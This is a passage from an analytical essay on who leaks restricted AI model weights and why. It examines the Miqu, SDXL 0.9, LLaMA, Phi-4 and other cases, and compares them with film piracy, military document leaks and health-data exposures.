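An independent test has since supported one part of the statement. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to tell from the weights alone whether two models descend from the same starting point. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, whose order depends on the random numbers that training starts from. Unit 500 in one model therefore has no special connection to unit 500 in a separately trained model. If one model descends from the other, the two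 units should still correspond.

The researchers paired the units of Llama 2 70B with the most similar units of Miqu, checked how closely the pairs followed the original order, and combined the results from all the layers. This gave a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this closely. For Miqu it was about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest value the computer could record. For two other models of the same design, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, it was 0.571 and 0.539, as expected from chance.

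So Miqu comes from Llama 2, as Mensch had written. This makes the rest of his technical account more believable, particularly since a company known for its own models had little to gain by falsely saying it had built on Meta's. The test is not evidence about who leaked the weights or why.

### "Might consider attribution"

Mensch also proposed an edit to the model's description on the page of the leaker, miqudev. The proposal was titled "might consider attribution", and the page's owner could accept or refuse it. VentureBeat and The Decoder both mistakenly describe it as a remark. The page's history credits the edit to an account in Mensch's name, and after it the description had grown from 491 bytes to about 8,500.

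A drawing probably explains the difference. The later description, *miqu 70b*, opens with the words "Leaked from" above a large picture in block characters that looks like Mistral's M-shaped logo. The rest of the text is nearly the same. Mensch seems to have asked the leaker for credit by supplying the company's logo. The Decoder was surely right to take this as a joke, although the request also put Mistral's name on a model that thousands of people were trying.

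The uploader accepted the edit. On February 4, four days after Mensch's statement, the same account approved another user's proposal, modster's *Add miku.mp4 to the readme*, with the comment "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Whoever controlled the account was still using it and joking with visitors, and had not deleted the files. A person in serious trouble with an employer would not usually behave this way. Perhaps the customer had not yet confronted the employee, or had treated the matter lightly. Mensch never linked miqudev to the employee, so the account may also have belonged to someone who received the files from the employee and redistributed them.

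### Why Mistral could afford to be mild

The Decoder found no sign that Mistral planned to have the model removed, and the files were still on Hugging Face in 2026. Meta had answered the LLaMA leak with legal notices. Mistral, unlike Meta at the time, could see how little those notices had achieved. When someone filed a report titled *Ethical issue(s)* asking Hugging Face to take Miqu down, other users replied that they would upload it again.

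Mistral also depended on the goodwill of the people downloading Miqu. It had built its reputation by publishing models in a style that looked a lot like leaking. Willison, in *Mixtral of experts*, describes how the company announced Mixtral in December 2023 by posting a link to an 87 GB torrent with no explanation, which he called "a neat marketing trick". Threatening hobbyists over a four-month-old model would have annoyed many of Mistral's most enthusiastic users. Joking with them carried no such risk, and by adding "stay tuned", Mistral used the leak to advertise its next model.

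Mensch may have had another reason to avoid a legal dispute, though there is no evidence that it influenced him. Mistral had built the model on Llama 2, which Meta licensed with conditions, and a user on miqudev's page had already asked whether those conditions applied to Miqu. A formal complaint would have led people to ask whether the conditions also applied to Mistral's dealings with its customers.

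Mistral's tone was friendly, but it still did not want to give away its best work. Four weeks later it launched a stronger model, which Willison noted in *Mistral Large* was, like Mistral Medium, available only through the company's API. Later in 2024, Nexesenex asked Mistral in *Miqu / Mistral Medium f16 / bf16 weights* to publish the 16-bit weights for people who lacked the hardware to run Mistral Large. Mensch has continued to use openness as a selling point. In *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, Goldman (2025) reported that he presented it as a way to compete with the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2026, The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers 'immense leverage'* observed that his case for open models was also a case for buying Mistral's products.

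### How far to trust Mistral's account

Mensch was in a good position to know which customer the model had come from. He wrote that the copy was watermarked, and if each customer's copy had a different hidden mark, Mistral could have traced the file within the three days before he posted. But he did not say that the marks differed or that Mistral had used them. A mark could identify only the customer, so Mistral would have needed the customer's help or a confession to learn which employee was responsible.

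"Over-enthusiastic" is a claim about the employee's state of mind, which is harder to check. Mensch may have heard it from the customer, who had good reason to describe its employee as overeager instead of hostile, or he may have guessed or picked a polite word. The description also suited Mistral because it placed the fault outside the company without insulting a client, and it made the leak sound like a compliment to the model.

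He also described the model as one that Mistral had "distributed quite openly", but said in the next sentence that it was for "a few selected customers". Perhaps he meant that Mistral had handed over the files with few formalities. If so, the employee may not have thought of them as a closely guarded secret, which would make enthusiasm a more natural explanation. But the phrase also played down the loss, and a company that had just lost control of a model would want to do that whether or not the description was accurate.

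Before January 31, some users suspected that Mistral had leaked the model for publicity. The unexplained torrents made this suspicion reasonable, and Mistral got a lot of attention. But a publicity stunt would have required Mistral to invent a guilty customer, which could have hurt its relations with real customers, and to reveal that it had built an early product on a competitor's model. Mistral could have gotten the same publicity honestly by publishing the model. The files are also consistent with a leak by a thief who broke into the customer's systems or by an employee with a grudge, but neither explanation matches Mensch's statement.

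The uploader's behavior gives Mensch's account some support. Someone who wanted to hurt Mistral would have had little reason to accept its logo, and anyone who wanted money would not have given the files away. The punning name and the jokes suggest someone who was enjoying the attention. If miqudev was the employee, this is better evidence of a leak by an enthusiast than anything known about the person who leaked LLaMA. If miqudev only redistributed the files, the only evidence of the employee's motive is one adjective from Mensch.

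## Which other weight leaks fit the pattern, and which only look like it?

Stable Diffusion XL 0.9, an image generator, is the closest match to LLaMA and Miqu. It spread by torrent in July 2023, when only approved researchers, testers and some well-known users were supposed to have the weights. Microsoft's Phi-4 fits more loosely, and nobody has established who leaked Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Other episodes that people called leaks began with a break-in, a mistake by the developer's own staff or a protest.

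### Stable Diffusion XL 0.9

Stability AI was known for image models that anyone could download. In June 2023 it announced SDXL 0.9, a nearly finished version of its next model. The company said it would share the weights for research only, for a limited period, and collect feedback before an open release of version 1.0 in mid-July. Researchers had to apply through Hugging Face using an academic email address, and the license barred commercial use. Other people could already make pictures with the model on Stability's website, but they couldn't download the weights.

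Some people got the weights without going through the application form. Civitai (2023), a site where people share image models, noted in its guide to the release that a number of testers and "community creators" had early access. The leaker could have been any of them or any approved researcher.

By about July 7 the model was on torrent sites, ahead of its expected release on July 18. The torrent was 91.3 GB, but Stability said the complete two-stage model had 6.6 billion parameters, which take up only 13.2 GB at 16 bits per weight or 26.4 GB at 32 bits. The torrent therefore probably held several copies of the same weights in different formats, which would happen if someone copied a whole project folder without sorting it.

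Hobbyists could use the files at once because, according to Stability, SDXL 0.9 ran on a home computer with an 8 GB graphics card. Many were tired of waiting. The first discussion on the model's Hugging Face page asked how long approval would take and drew 91 comments. On July 7 someone started another, *please hurry* (2023), with the message "cmon release it already." These complaints explain why so many people wanted a leaked copy, but they are weaker evidence about the leaker, who already had the model.

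Stability asked Hugging Face to remove copies. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member multimodalart told a user that Stability had found its model in the user's project. Hugging Face made the project private and offered to restore it once the leaked model was gone. The user deleted the folder. Civitai was more cautious than most redistributors. It uploaded the model to its own site but kept it closed until Stability gave permission.

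Civitai also warned that malicious files were circulating under SDXL's name. It told readers never to open a suspicious file in the older .ckpt format, which can contain code that runs when someone loads the model. Stability was using only .safetensors, a format that stores the weights without any code. Fakes are hard to spot because people who download a leaked model often have no official copy to compare it with.

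On July 9 Civitai reported that Stability had quietly let everyone download version 0.9, still under the research license. Two days later the application form was back, but Stability was accepting every application. Accepting everyone keeps no one out, though the developer still gets a list of names and applicants still have to agree to the license.

The timing suggests that the leak led Stability to open access early, although Civitai had seen no announcement explaining the decision. The finished model, version 1.0, still came out slightly later than planned, on July 26, about 19 days after the torrent appeared.

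Neither the leaker's name nor a statement of motive has become public. But a thief would have had trouble selling a model that was about to become free, and someone with a grudge could have done Stability little damage by publishing it 11 days early. An enthusiast had more to gain, because 11 days is a long time to people competing to try a new model first.

### The first Stable Diffusion

Something similar reportedly happened to Stability AI a year earlier. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* described a first stage in which only approved researchers would get the weights, with a public release to follow soon. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* puts their number at just over a thousand. More than 10,000 beta testers also made pictures with the model, but on Stability's computers, so they had no weights to leak.

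The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that Stable Diffusion reportedly leaked on 4chan before its public release, and that users there made fake pornographic images of celebrities with it. The entry is dated August 17, 2022, five days before the release. Only the developers, their partners and approved researchers should have had the weights then, so an authorized recipient is the most likely source of the leak. But the entry rests on a single report and is mainly about the fake images.

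Stability kept much the same arrangement for SDXL 0.9. This makes sense if it thought an early leak would do little harm, since it was going to publish both models anyway.

### Llama 3.1 405B

By 2024, Meta was letting anyone download its Llama models under a license. It released the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, on July 23, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*. About a day earlier, a torrent of what appeared to be the same model was circulating on 4chan.

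Reports give different sizes for the files. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) gives about 763.84 GB, while GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* gives almost 820 GB. The two figures are probably the same size in different units. Many programs count a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, or about 1.074 billion, and 763.84 × 1.074 is about 820. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 GB at 16 bits per weight, so the files were the right size for a full-precision copy.

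The leak gave people very little extra time with the model. Wallstreetcn reported a download speed of around 14 MB per second, so downloading 820 GB would have taken about 16 hours. Someone who started at once would have finished only hours before the official release. Running the model would then have required several data-center processors, which few hobbyists have.

No explanation for the Llama 3.1 405B leak has firm evidence. NewBeeNLP, in *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM*, wrote that a copy had appeared on Hugging Face and then vanished, "apparently" because its owner had failed to make it private in time. GenAI360 also called the leak "accidental", in quotation marks. Neither named the owner or said how they knew. If the account belonged to a company preparing to offer the model, and someone there chose the wrong setting, the leak was a spill. Whoever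 then turned the files into a torrent was a redistributor.

Wallstreetcn also repeated a claim that the leak came from the GitHub page of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. GitHub does not accept ordinary files nearly as large as the weights, so the Azure page is a more plausible source for the model's test results, which leaked at the same time.

Wallstreetcn's third suggestion was that Meta had leaked the model on purpose, as it had supposedly done with LLaMA. There is no good evidence that Meta leaked LLaMA, and it would have gained little by leaking this model a day before publishing it. An enthusiast working for a partner could have posted the model deliberately, but nothing on record supports this over a mistake.

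### Phi-4

Microsoft announced Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, in December 2024. It was first available only through Azure, under a license for noncommercial use. Microsoft planned to put the weights on Hugging Face the following week, according to *Phi-4 Beats Models Five Times Its Size*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI.

Willison (2024) found an unauthorized copy of Phi-4 easier to get than the official one. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, he wrote on December 15 that he "couldn't figure out" how to get the model on Azure. He had instead downloaded an unofficial 8.4 GB quantized copy from a Hugging Face user called matteogeniaccio, and it worked.

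A user named nightflightdk objected in *Legal issue(s)* that the person who uploaded Phi-4 was neither one of its authors nor a Microsoft employee, and that the authors had a right to finish checking the model. One reply was that goodwill is a moral matter and cannot be enforced. Another was that Microsoft had broken its promise to publish that week. A third person, who claimed to be an intellectual property lawyer, said that the uploader had at most broken a contract, and that Microsoft had lost nothing because it already offered the model for free.

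Microsoft published the weights on January 8, 2025, according to an update to The Decoder's *Microsoft releases full Phi-4 model with weights under MIT license* (2024). The MIT license allows almost any use, including commercial use. The Digital Insider's *Microsoft releases Phi-4 language model on Hugging Face* (2025) quotes Microsoft engineer Shital Shah mentioning the "bootlegged" copies alongside the public's excitement about the model. matteogeniaccio then replaced the unofficial page with a note (*phi-4*) saying the page was "no longer relevant" and directing readers to files from "reputable users".

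If the first uploader downloaded Phi-4 from Azure and accepted the license there, the case meets both tests for an enthusiast leak. The uploader would have had legitimate access, and the uploads look like an attempt to save people trouble, with no sign of hostility. But the case is mild, because Microsoft had placed few restrictions on who could get the model and had already said it would soon remove them.

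### The theft of NovelAI's models

In October 2022 an intruder took models and source code from NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and generating anime-style pictures. The files then spread much as LLaMA's did five months later. Hobbyists shared them on 4chan for free, adapted them to run on cheaper computers and put copies on GitHub.

NovelAI's developer, Anlatan, responded with legal demands. In one published by GitHub (2022), it asked for the removal of a project with "4chan-lowvram" in its name, along with 23 copies. Anlatan said that the project linked to the stolen software and contained some of the code from Anlatan's servers. It also said that the same user had distributed its model once before and had never had permission to see the private project the code came from. The same month, Anlatan complained to Google about a program on Google's computers that distributed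 the leaked files. A Hugging Face discussion, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, quotes that complaint.

The NovelAI leak falls outside the definition because the person who first took the files had no right to them, although many of the people who later shared them were probably enthusiasts. Better vetting of recipients might have prevented the LLaMA leak, but it could not have prevented this one.

NovelAI had built these models on Stable Diffusion, whose license lets people share modified versions but does not oblige them to. Some users still argued that nobody could steal the models, and one commenter on Hugging Face wrongly concluded from the license that they belonged to everyone.

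### Mistakes by the developer

*Leak suggests OpenAI's open-source AI model release is imminent* (Daws, 2025), published on August 1, 2025 and reprinted by TAO Daily, reported that OpenAI was about to publish models whose weights anyone could download. Screenshots showed Hugging Face projects with names ending in "gpt-oss-120b" and "gpt-oss-20b", on accounts whose members included OpenAI staff. The projects had since disappeared. A leaked settings file also showed that the larger model had 128 specialized parts, four of which handled each piece of text.

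*Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) announced the release of both models on August 5. In the four days before that, outsiders learned the models' names, sizes and design, but the article does not mention anyone obtaining the weights. A Hacker News discussion, which frontpage copied, was titled "OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face". The first commenters disputed the word "leaks". One preferred "uploads", another suggested "accidentally reveals", and the first replied "accidentally on purpose". Whether or not the upload was deliberate, the files came from the developer's side, and no outside recipient broke a promise.

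Microsoft's mistake with WizardLM-2 in April 2024 had larger consequences because people did get the weights. Its researchers published the model and deleted it a few hours later. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, quoting The Information, reports that they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face.

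The people who kept WizardLM-2 in circulation did so against Microsoft's wishes, much as Presser acted against the developer's wishes with LLaMA. But Microsoft had offered WizardLM-2 to the public, so they broke no one's trust by downloading it. The case is better described as a release that Microsoft failed to withdraw than as a leak.

### The Sora protest

In November 2024 a group of artists OpenAI had invited to test Sora, its unreleased video generator, gave the public access to it. They put up a page on Hugging Face where anyone could type a description of a video, and the page sent the request to OpenAI using the artists' access. In an open letter they accused OpenAI of using artists for unpaid testing and publicity. OpenAI suspended the early-access program within hours and released Sora to paying customers about two weeks later.

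Like the Miqu leaker, the artists were authorized recipients who acted deliberately, but they had a different motive and announced it. They also never had the weights, so OpenAI could end the disclosure by cutting off access, which Mistral could not do after the Miqu leak.

### Leaks in 2025 and 2026

No public report from 2025 or 2026 describes a clear new case of an authorized recipient publishing restricted weights. News stories from these years use "leak" for several other things:

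- **Documents.** The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning* is about a wrongly configured website that exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, some of which described an unreleased model. The model itself did not get out.
- **Source code.** In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) covers this together with Anthropic's complaint that Chinese companies had used large networks of accounts to copy Claude's abilities, which they could do without ever having its weights.
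- **Hacked data.** According to OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026), a hacker obtained source code and customer data from the music generator Suno. The account does not mention weights.
- **Unauthorized use.** Fortune (2026) called it a leak when a group got into Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly through a vendor, but this too was use of a hosted model.

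The lack of new cases may mean that developers have become more careful. It may also mean that enthusiasts have less reason to leak, now that strong models with downloadable weights are common. Developers usually offer the most capable models only through hosted access, so customers have no file to pass on.

### The cases compared

| Case | Source's legitimate access | Evidence of motive | Time to official release | Developer's response | Enthusiast leak? |
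|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Likely; about a thousand researchers had the weights | None | 5 days | Released the model | Possibly |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Very probable; the torrent contained an applicant's link | Free upload among hobbyists | This version stayed restricted | Legal notices | Probably |
| SDXL 0.9, July 2023 | Likely; researchers, testers and creators had copies | Free upload of a model that was about to be free | About 2 days for 0.9, 19 for version 1.0 | Takedown requests, then access for all applicants | Probably |
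| Miqu, January 2024 | Yes, according to Mistral | Mistral's word "over-enthusiastic"; the uploader's jokes | Never released | A joke; no known takedown request | Probably |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Unknown | None | About 1 day | Released the model | Unknown |
| Phi-4, December 2024 | Likely, through Azure | Convenience; one uploader retired the copy | About 3½ weeks | Released the model under a freer license | Yes, in a mild form |
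| NovelAI, October 2022 | None | Unknown | Never released | Legal notices | No, theft |
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | The public had access for a few hours | Users wanted to keep the model available | Release came first | Deleted its own copy | No, withdrawn release |
| Sora, November 2024 | Yes, but only to a hosted model | Open letter of protest | About 2 weeks | Suspended access | No, protest without weights |
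| gpt-oss, August 2025 | The developer's own staff | Probably a mistake | 4 days | Released the models | No, early exposure |

In four of the first six cases, the developer was days or weeks from publishing the model. More people have copies shortly before a release, and each can tell themselves that an early upload will do no harm. The two exceptions, LLaMA and Miqu, are also the only leaks of the six that gave the public models it would not otherwise have had.

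### What the table leaves out

The table covers only leaks that became public. If an approved researcher gives a copy of a model to a friend who doesn't pass it on, no one else is likely to find out. Private sharing may well be more common than public leaks, since it takes less effort and carries less risk. Espionage and secret sales rarely become public either.

This makes enthusiasts look more important than they may be. Suppose enthusiasts leak ten models and spies copy another ten. If all ten enthusiast leaks become public but only one of the spies' does, enthusiasts will appear to be responsible for 10 of 11 leaks, or 91%, when their true share is half. The known cases are evidence that enthusiast leaks happen, but we can't use them to estimate what share of all leaks enthusiasts cause.

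Official records also have gaps. Hugging Face's *Takedown notices* is a public list of removal demands that runs from 2022 to July 2024. It includes NovelAI's demand and Meta's over LLaMA, but has no entry for Miqu or for SDXL 0.9, even though the site's staff removed copies of SDXL 0.9 at Stability's request.

The list includes a demand Stability made on October 20, 2022, over a model that was arguably never leaked. Runway, a company that had helped develop Stable Diffusion, had just published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. A Hugging Face staff member, julien-c, wrote in the discussion *Legal issue(s)* that Stability had asked for the model's removal and called it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face did not know what the two companies had agreed, so it asked both to explain publicly. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach, since a Runway researcher had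 co-developed the model and its license was open. He also thanked Stability for donating the computing power. Stability then withdrew its demand.

Without Runway's reply, this might have been recorded as a trusted partner leaking a model. GitHub publishes the takedown demands it receives, but warns readers that it doesn't judge whether they are justified. A demand records what the developer chose to call the event, and developers have different reasons for their choice. Stability had reason to call the publication a leak because it wanted the model taken down, while Mistral, which wanted to keep a customer and its own fans, had reason to call its leaker over-enthusiastic. A company that wants to avoid embarrassment may not report a leak at all.

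## Why do people leak models they admire?

None of the people who leaked LLaMA, Miqu or SDXL 0.9 has publicly explained why, so we have to infer their motives mainly from how they did it. The Miqu leak seems to have been motivated by enthusiasm and a wish for standing among other users. The Phi-4 leak seems to have been a matter of convenience, and the few facts about LLaMA's leaker fit several motives. Leaks in other fields are better documented, including one in a criminal case, and they show that people with legitimate access have broken much stricter rules to win an argument or impress a few dozen online friends.

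### Three motives and a rival

An enthusiast likes the model and wants other people to have it. Much of the pleasure is in comparing notes, which requires other people to have the model too. Hobbyists who get hold of a model also write software for it and build derivatives, as Miqu's users did within days, and the leaker can then use these.

Someone who wants status can get it by leaking a model that nobody else can supply, because the leak proves they have access others lack. Only the first uploader gets this credit, and nobody needs the uploader after an official release.

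Some people leak a model for convenience, while trying to get other work done. A researcher might send her copy to a colleague who is still waiting for approval, or an engineer might share a file through a public website because the company's transfer system keeps failing. Such people may hardly think of themselves as leaking anything.

A competing explanation is that the leaker believes in open research. They think the public should have the model regardless of its quality, and would post it even if nobody praised them for it. Such a leak can still be an enthusiast leak, but the leaker acts on principle rather than out of affection for the model.

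Each motive should leave different traces:

| Motive | Timing | Place | Name | Effort on the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasm | Soon after getting the model | Where people will run it | Unimportant | High, with usable formats and instructions |
| Status | Before anyone else can post it | Where the leaker's peers will see it | One that can collect credit, even if invented | Enough to impress; the leaker comes back for reactions |
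| Convenience | When the approved route is slow | Wherever the person already has an account | Often the person's usual account | Low, with the folder left as it was |
| Belief in open research | When a developer withholds a model | Somewhere hard to take down | Any, but with a stated reason | The most complete copy available |

Anonymity is the weakest of these clues, because anyone with a job or contract to lose has reason to hide, whatever the motive. A pseudonym that the leaker keeps using afterward is more informative, because it suggests the person cares about that name's reputation.

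### How the AI cases fit

LLaMA's leaker seems to have made little effort, since the torrent apparently still contained a personal download link, which is consistent with leaking for convenience. But someone who only wanted to help a colleague would have sent the files privately rather than post them in a 4chan discussion about chatbots. Posting there better fits an enthusiast, or a regular who wanted to impress the others. Whoever posted the link also used a name, "llamanon", on a board where most people post without one.

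Miqu's uploader took much more trouble, providing ready-to-run files and instructions. This suggests they wanted the model to work well for other people, and their jokes suggest they also enjoyed being the source. Convenience explains little, since the customer presumably already had a working copy.

Neither enthusiasm nor status easily explains the timing of the Miqu leak if the employee had been excited about the model since the fall. By Mensch's account, the model was about four months old, so the employee would have waited a long time to share it. But Mensch did not say when the customer received the file, and the employee may have first seen it in January.

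The oversized SDXL 0.9 torrent suggests that its leaker was in a hurry. Someone competing to be first would rush, and so would an impatient enthusiast.

Phi-4 is the clearest case of people sharing a model for convenience. The unofficial copies let people avoid a confusing official route. Once Microsoft had published the weights, matteogeniaccio gave up the unofficial page, which someone seeking credit would have had less reason to do.

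Belief in open research explains why people downloaded the leaked models better than it explains why anyone leaked them. In four of the six cases that might be enthusiast leaks, the developer was about to publish the model anyway, so a believer had little to gain by leaking it. LLaMA is the best candidate for a leak motivated by this belief, because Meta was withholding the model and the torrent contained all four sizes at full precision. But believers usually want others to know their reasons, as the artists who opened Sora to the public did, and no manifesto accompanied either LLaMA or Miqu. A believer would also have wanted to publish Miqu's 16-bit weights, though the leaker may not have had them.

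People can hold several of these motives at once, as Presser did when he spread LLaMA.

### The audience for Miqu

A leaker who wants to please people needs an audience that welcomes the leak. The comments on *Ethical issue(s)*, a Hugging Face report about Miqu, show how one such audience reacted. The person who filed the report wanted the model removed unless the uploader explained where it came from. They argued that users owed Mistral respect for the models it had already given away, and that tolerating a leak would discourage other companies from publishing on the site.

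Almost everyone who replied disagreed, and many were delighted. One person wrote, "Gods, I love this community." Another said a leak "feels like striking gold". A third wrote a mock-romantic scene, in the style of chatbot fiction, in which miqudev feels the lawyers' breath on his collar. Such teasing turns an unknown uploader into a character people talk about and root for. Others promised to keep the files available, so the uploader could be confident that the model would survive a takedown.

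The commenters also offered justifications for the leak. One said that Llama 2, which Meta had published for anyone to download, would not exist if LLaMA had not leaked, but claimed to be neither condemning nor condoning anything. Another said that Mistral did not seem to care. The longest comment compared the risk of misuse to reckless driving, which is no reason to ban cars, and called keeping Miqu online "a digital middle finger" to the idea of locking such technology in a corporate vault.

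The most common argument was that the files were already public, so removing them would achieve nothing. This is a fair reason not to bother with a takedown, but it doesn't justify the first upload, which made the files public. Someone thinking of leaking the next model could easily miss the difference and notice only that nearly everyone sided with the leaker.

These comments appeared after Mensch's statement, so they cannot have prompted the Miqu leak, though the welcome LLaMA received ten months earlier could have. The commenters had also sought out a leaked model's page, so Mistral's customers or staff might have reacted very differently.

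The employee could enjoy this welcome only as "miqudev", or not at all if someone else ran the account. A leaker can't put the leak on a résumé, because claiming credit would mean confessing. A pseudonym can still bring status in communities where people know one another only by pseudonyms. Without a second model, though, that status lasts about as long as the first model stays interesting, and miqudev's phrase "first model in the potential series" reads like an attempt to keep people watching. This is a small reward for risking a job, but people in other fields have risked far more for less, so its size is not a good reason to doubt the status explanation.

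### Pirated films

Film studios, like AI developers, have to give an unfinished or unreleased product to many people outside the company. In *Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in the Movie Production and Distribution Process* (2003), Byers, Cranor and colleagues tried to measure how many pirated copies came from these people. They started with 312 films that had been among the 50 most popular in US theaters between January 2002 and June 2003. An online index of pirated files listed 183 of them. The researchers downloaded a small part of each of the 285 copies they could find and had people examine the picture and sound for signs of where the copy came from.

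They counted a copy as an insider's if it met any one of five conditions:

- It appeared before the film reached theaters.
- It was visibly unfinished, for instance with a microphone hanging into the shot.
- It carried a studio's text or watermark.
- It combined a good recording of the screen with sound taken directly from the projector, and appeared before the film was on sale.
- It was clearly made from a DVD or videotape that was not yet on sale.

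By this method, 220 of the 285 copies, or 77%, came from insiders. Only 5% of the films already out on DVD first appeared in the index after their DVD release, so customers copying their own discs were a minor source.

The 77% is a share of copies, not of films, and it depends on a broad definition. Byers and colleagues counted everyone in the chain except the final customer as an insider, including projectionists, factory workers and shop assistants. Only 35 copies carried a visible studio marking, and most of the others must have qualified because they appeared too early. Some of those may have come from customers whose local shop sold the DVD before it was supposed to. The index also tended to leave out poor copies, many of them filmed from a theater seat, which would make the insiders' share look larger. Other errors make it look smaller, since a pirate can cut out a studio's markings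 before uploading.

The study did not examine motive, and some people copying films at the time did it for money. It mentions a man charged with filming at critics' screenings who reportedly ran a lucrative business with 11 video recorders at home.

One case they describe, the leak of *The Hulk*, is closer to a model leak. An employee of a New York advertising firm promoting the film gave a tape of an unfinished version to a friend. The friend passed it to Kerry Gonzalez, who put it online two weeks before the premiere and later pleaded guilty to copyright infringement. The employee may have meant only to do a friend a favor. The film passed through two more people before it became public, and the same could have happened to the LLaMA download link.

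The film study is better evidence about opportunity than about motive. People want a film most when it is new, and at that point a good copy almost has to come from an insider. This is even more true of AI models, because a moviegoer can at least film the screen, while a user of a hosted model can only train another model to imitate its answers.

### Arguments about tanks

Players of *War Thunder*, an online combat game, drive and fly detailed copies of real military vehicles. They often argue on the game's forum about whether a copy is accurate, and Sandboxx's *How serious are 'War Thunder's' classified document leaks?* explains that some post restricted documents to prove they are right.

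In June 2021 a War Thunder player called Pyrophoric posted images from documents about Britain's Challenger 2 tank because, according to TechRadar, he thought the game had the tank wrong. A few months later a player posted pages from the manual of France's Leclerc tank. PC Gamer's *War Thunder fan leaks classified military documents to win an argument* reports that this player mentioned having been in the vehicle, which suggests a former or serving crew member. Sports Illustrated's *War Thunder players leak restricted military documents* lists later posts about an attack helicopter, Chinese anti-armor shells and the F-16 fighter. GamesRadar's *For the second time this week, fans of this war game* reports two such leaks on successive days in January 2023. The computer maker Acer's *War Thunder's History of Classified Document Leaks* adds leaks about Russian tanks and the Eurofighter Typhoon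 in 2024, and of a manual for the Harrier jet in June 2025.

The motive is unusually clear when players leak documents to win an argument about a vehicle in a game. They want to be right in front of people who care about the same obscure subject, and perhaps also want the developer to correct the vehicle. When they leak depends on the dispute. They post under their usual forum names because each wants to be the one who wins, and they use a moderated forum where the documents are sure to be removed within hours.

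*War Thunder*'s forum is also less welcoming to leakers than Miqu's page was. Other players reported the Leclerc pages and argued over whether they were classified, and a moderator told everyone that such posts put lives at risk. According to Acer, moderators delete the documents and ban the player each time. Disapproval and bans may have deterred many people, but the leaks have still gone on for at least four years.

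The comparison with AI models has limits. The Harrier manual carried a "Distribution Statement C", a US marking that limits who may receive a document but is not a level of secrecy, although the press usually calls all these documents classified. Most of the players never showed how they got their documents, and some may have found them online, which would make them redistributors. The players used a few pages of a manual to support an argument, whereas people want a leaked model for its own sake.

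### Jack Teixeira's online friends

Jack Teixeira's case is the best documented leak here because it ended in court. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, he maintained the classified computers of an intelligence unit in Massachusetts and received a top-secret clearance for this work in 2021. From about January 2022, he shared secret information on Discord, an online chat service. He began by typing it out and also posted images of hundreds of documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine.

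He first shared the material on a Discord server with about 30 members, most of them fans of a YouTuber who made videos about guns (Snopes, 2023). Other users then passed it on, and the Defense Department announced an investigation in April 2023. By the Justice Department's dates, he had been leaking for more than a year before the public knew. Someone who shares a model's weights in a private chat could go unnoticed in the same way.

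Prosecutors and defense lawyers described Teixeira's motive differently, but neither side said he wanted to help an enemy or make money. ABC7's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* quotes prosecutors as saying he did it "to feed his own ego and impress his anonymous friends". His lawyers told the court that he was an autistic and isolated young man who spent most of his time online. According to PBS, they said he meant to educate his friends about world events and never to harm the United States. These descriptions are compatible, since using documents nobody else has to explain the news to friends can also impress them. He pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide between them.

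He took these risks knowingly. His superiors had warned him twice after he began looking into intelligence unrelated to his job. Shortly before his arrest, he destroyed his devices and urged his friends to delete their messages. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison when he was 22.

This makes it easier to believe that an employee would leak Miqu for a few days of applause, with much less at stake. But Teixeira's friends had known him for many months, while miqudev was addressing strangers. Unlike an approved LLaMA researcher, Teixeira went looking for documents he had no reason to read, on computers the Air National Guard had given him access to for repairs. His case may also be unrepresentative, because people who leak to impress others leave witnesses. That makes them easier to catch than people who leak for quieter reasons, so they are probably overrepresented among the known cases.

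### Health data from approved researchers

UK Biobank, a charity, holds health and genetic data on half a million volunteers and shares it with vetted researchers, much as a developer shares model weights in a gated release. Every researcher and institution signs a contract promising not to pass the data on, and until 2024 most of them could download it to their own computers.

Some of this data has repeatedly turned up on public websites. *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (Collins, 2026) gives UK Biobank's explanation. Scientific journals often require researchers to publish the code behind their results, and a small proportion of the more than 20,000 approved scientists unintentionally uploaded participants' data along with it. UK Biobank first found an example in 2022 and told researchers then that such uploads were unacceptable. It believed that the great majority already knew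 the rules, but the problem grew in 2025, when it says more journals were encouraging researchers to share code.

Rocher and Morley's *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* cites a Guardian investigation that counted at least 80 legal takedown notices. One exposed file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 people. Rocher has since said that the data leaked publicly "hundreds of times in the past year" (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*).

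Eighty notices for 20,000 researchers would be one for every 250, but this ratio doesn't measure how often researchers leak data. An analysis in the online discussion *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub* suggests that UK Biobank sends notices only as a last resort, when it cannot identify the person behind an account, and that many of these people probably never had approval. If so, some of them would be redistributors. The count would also exclude approved researchers who removed their files when asked.

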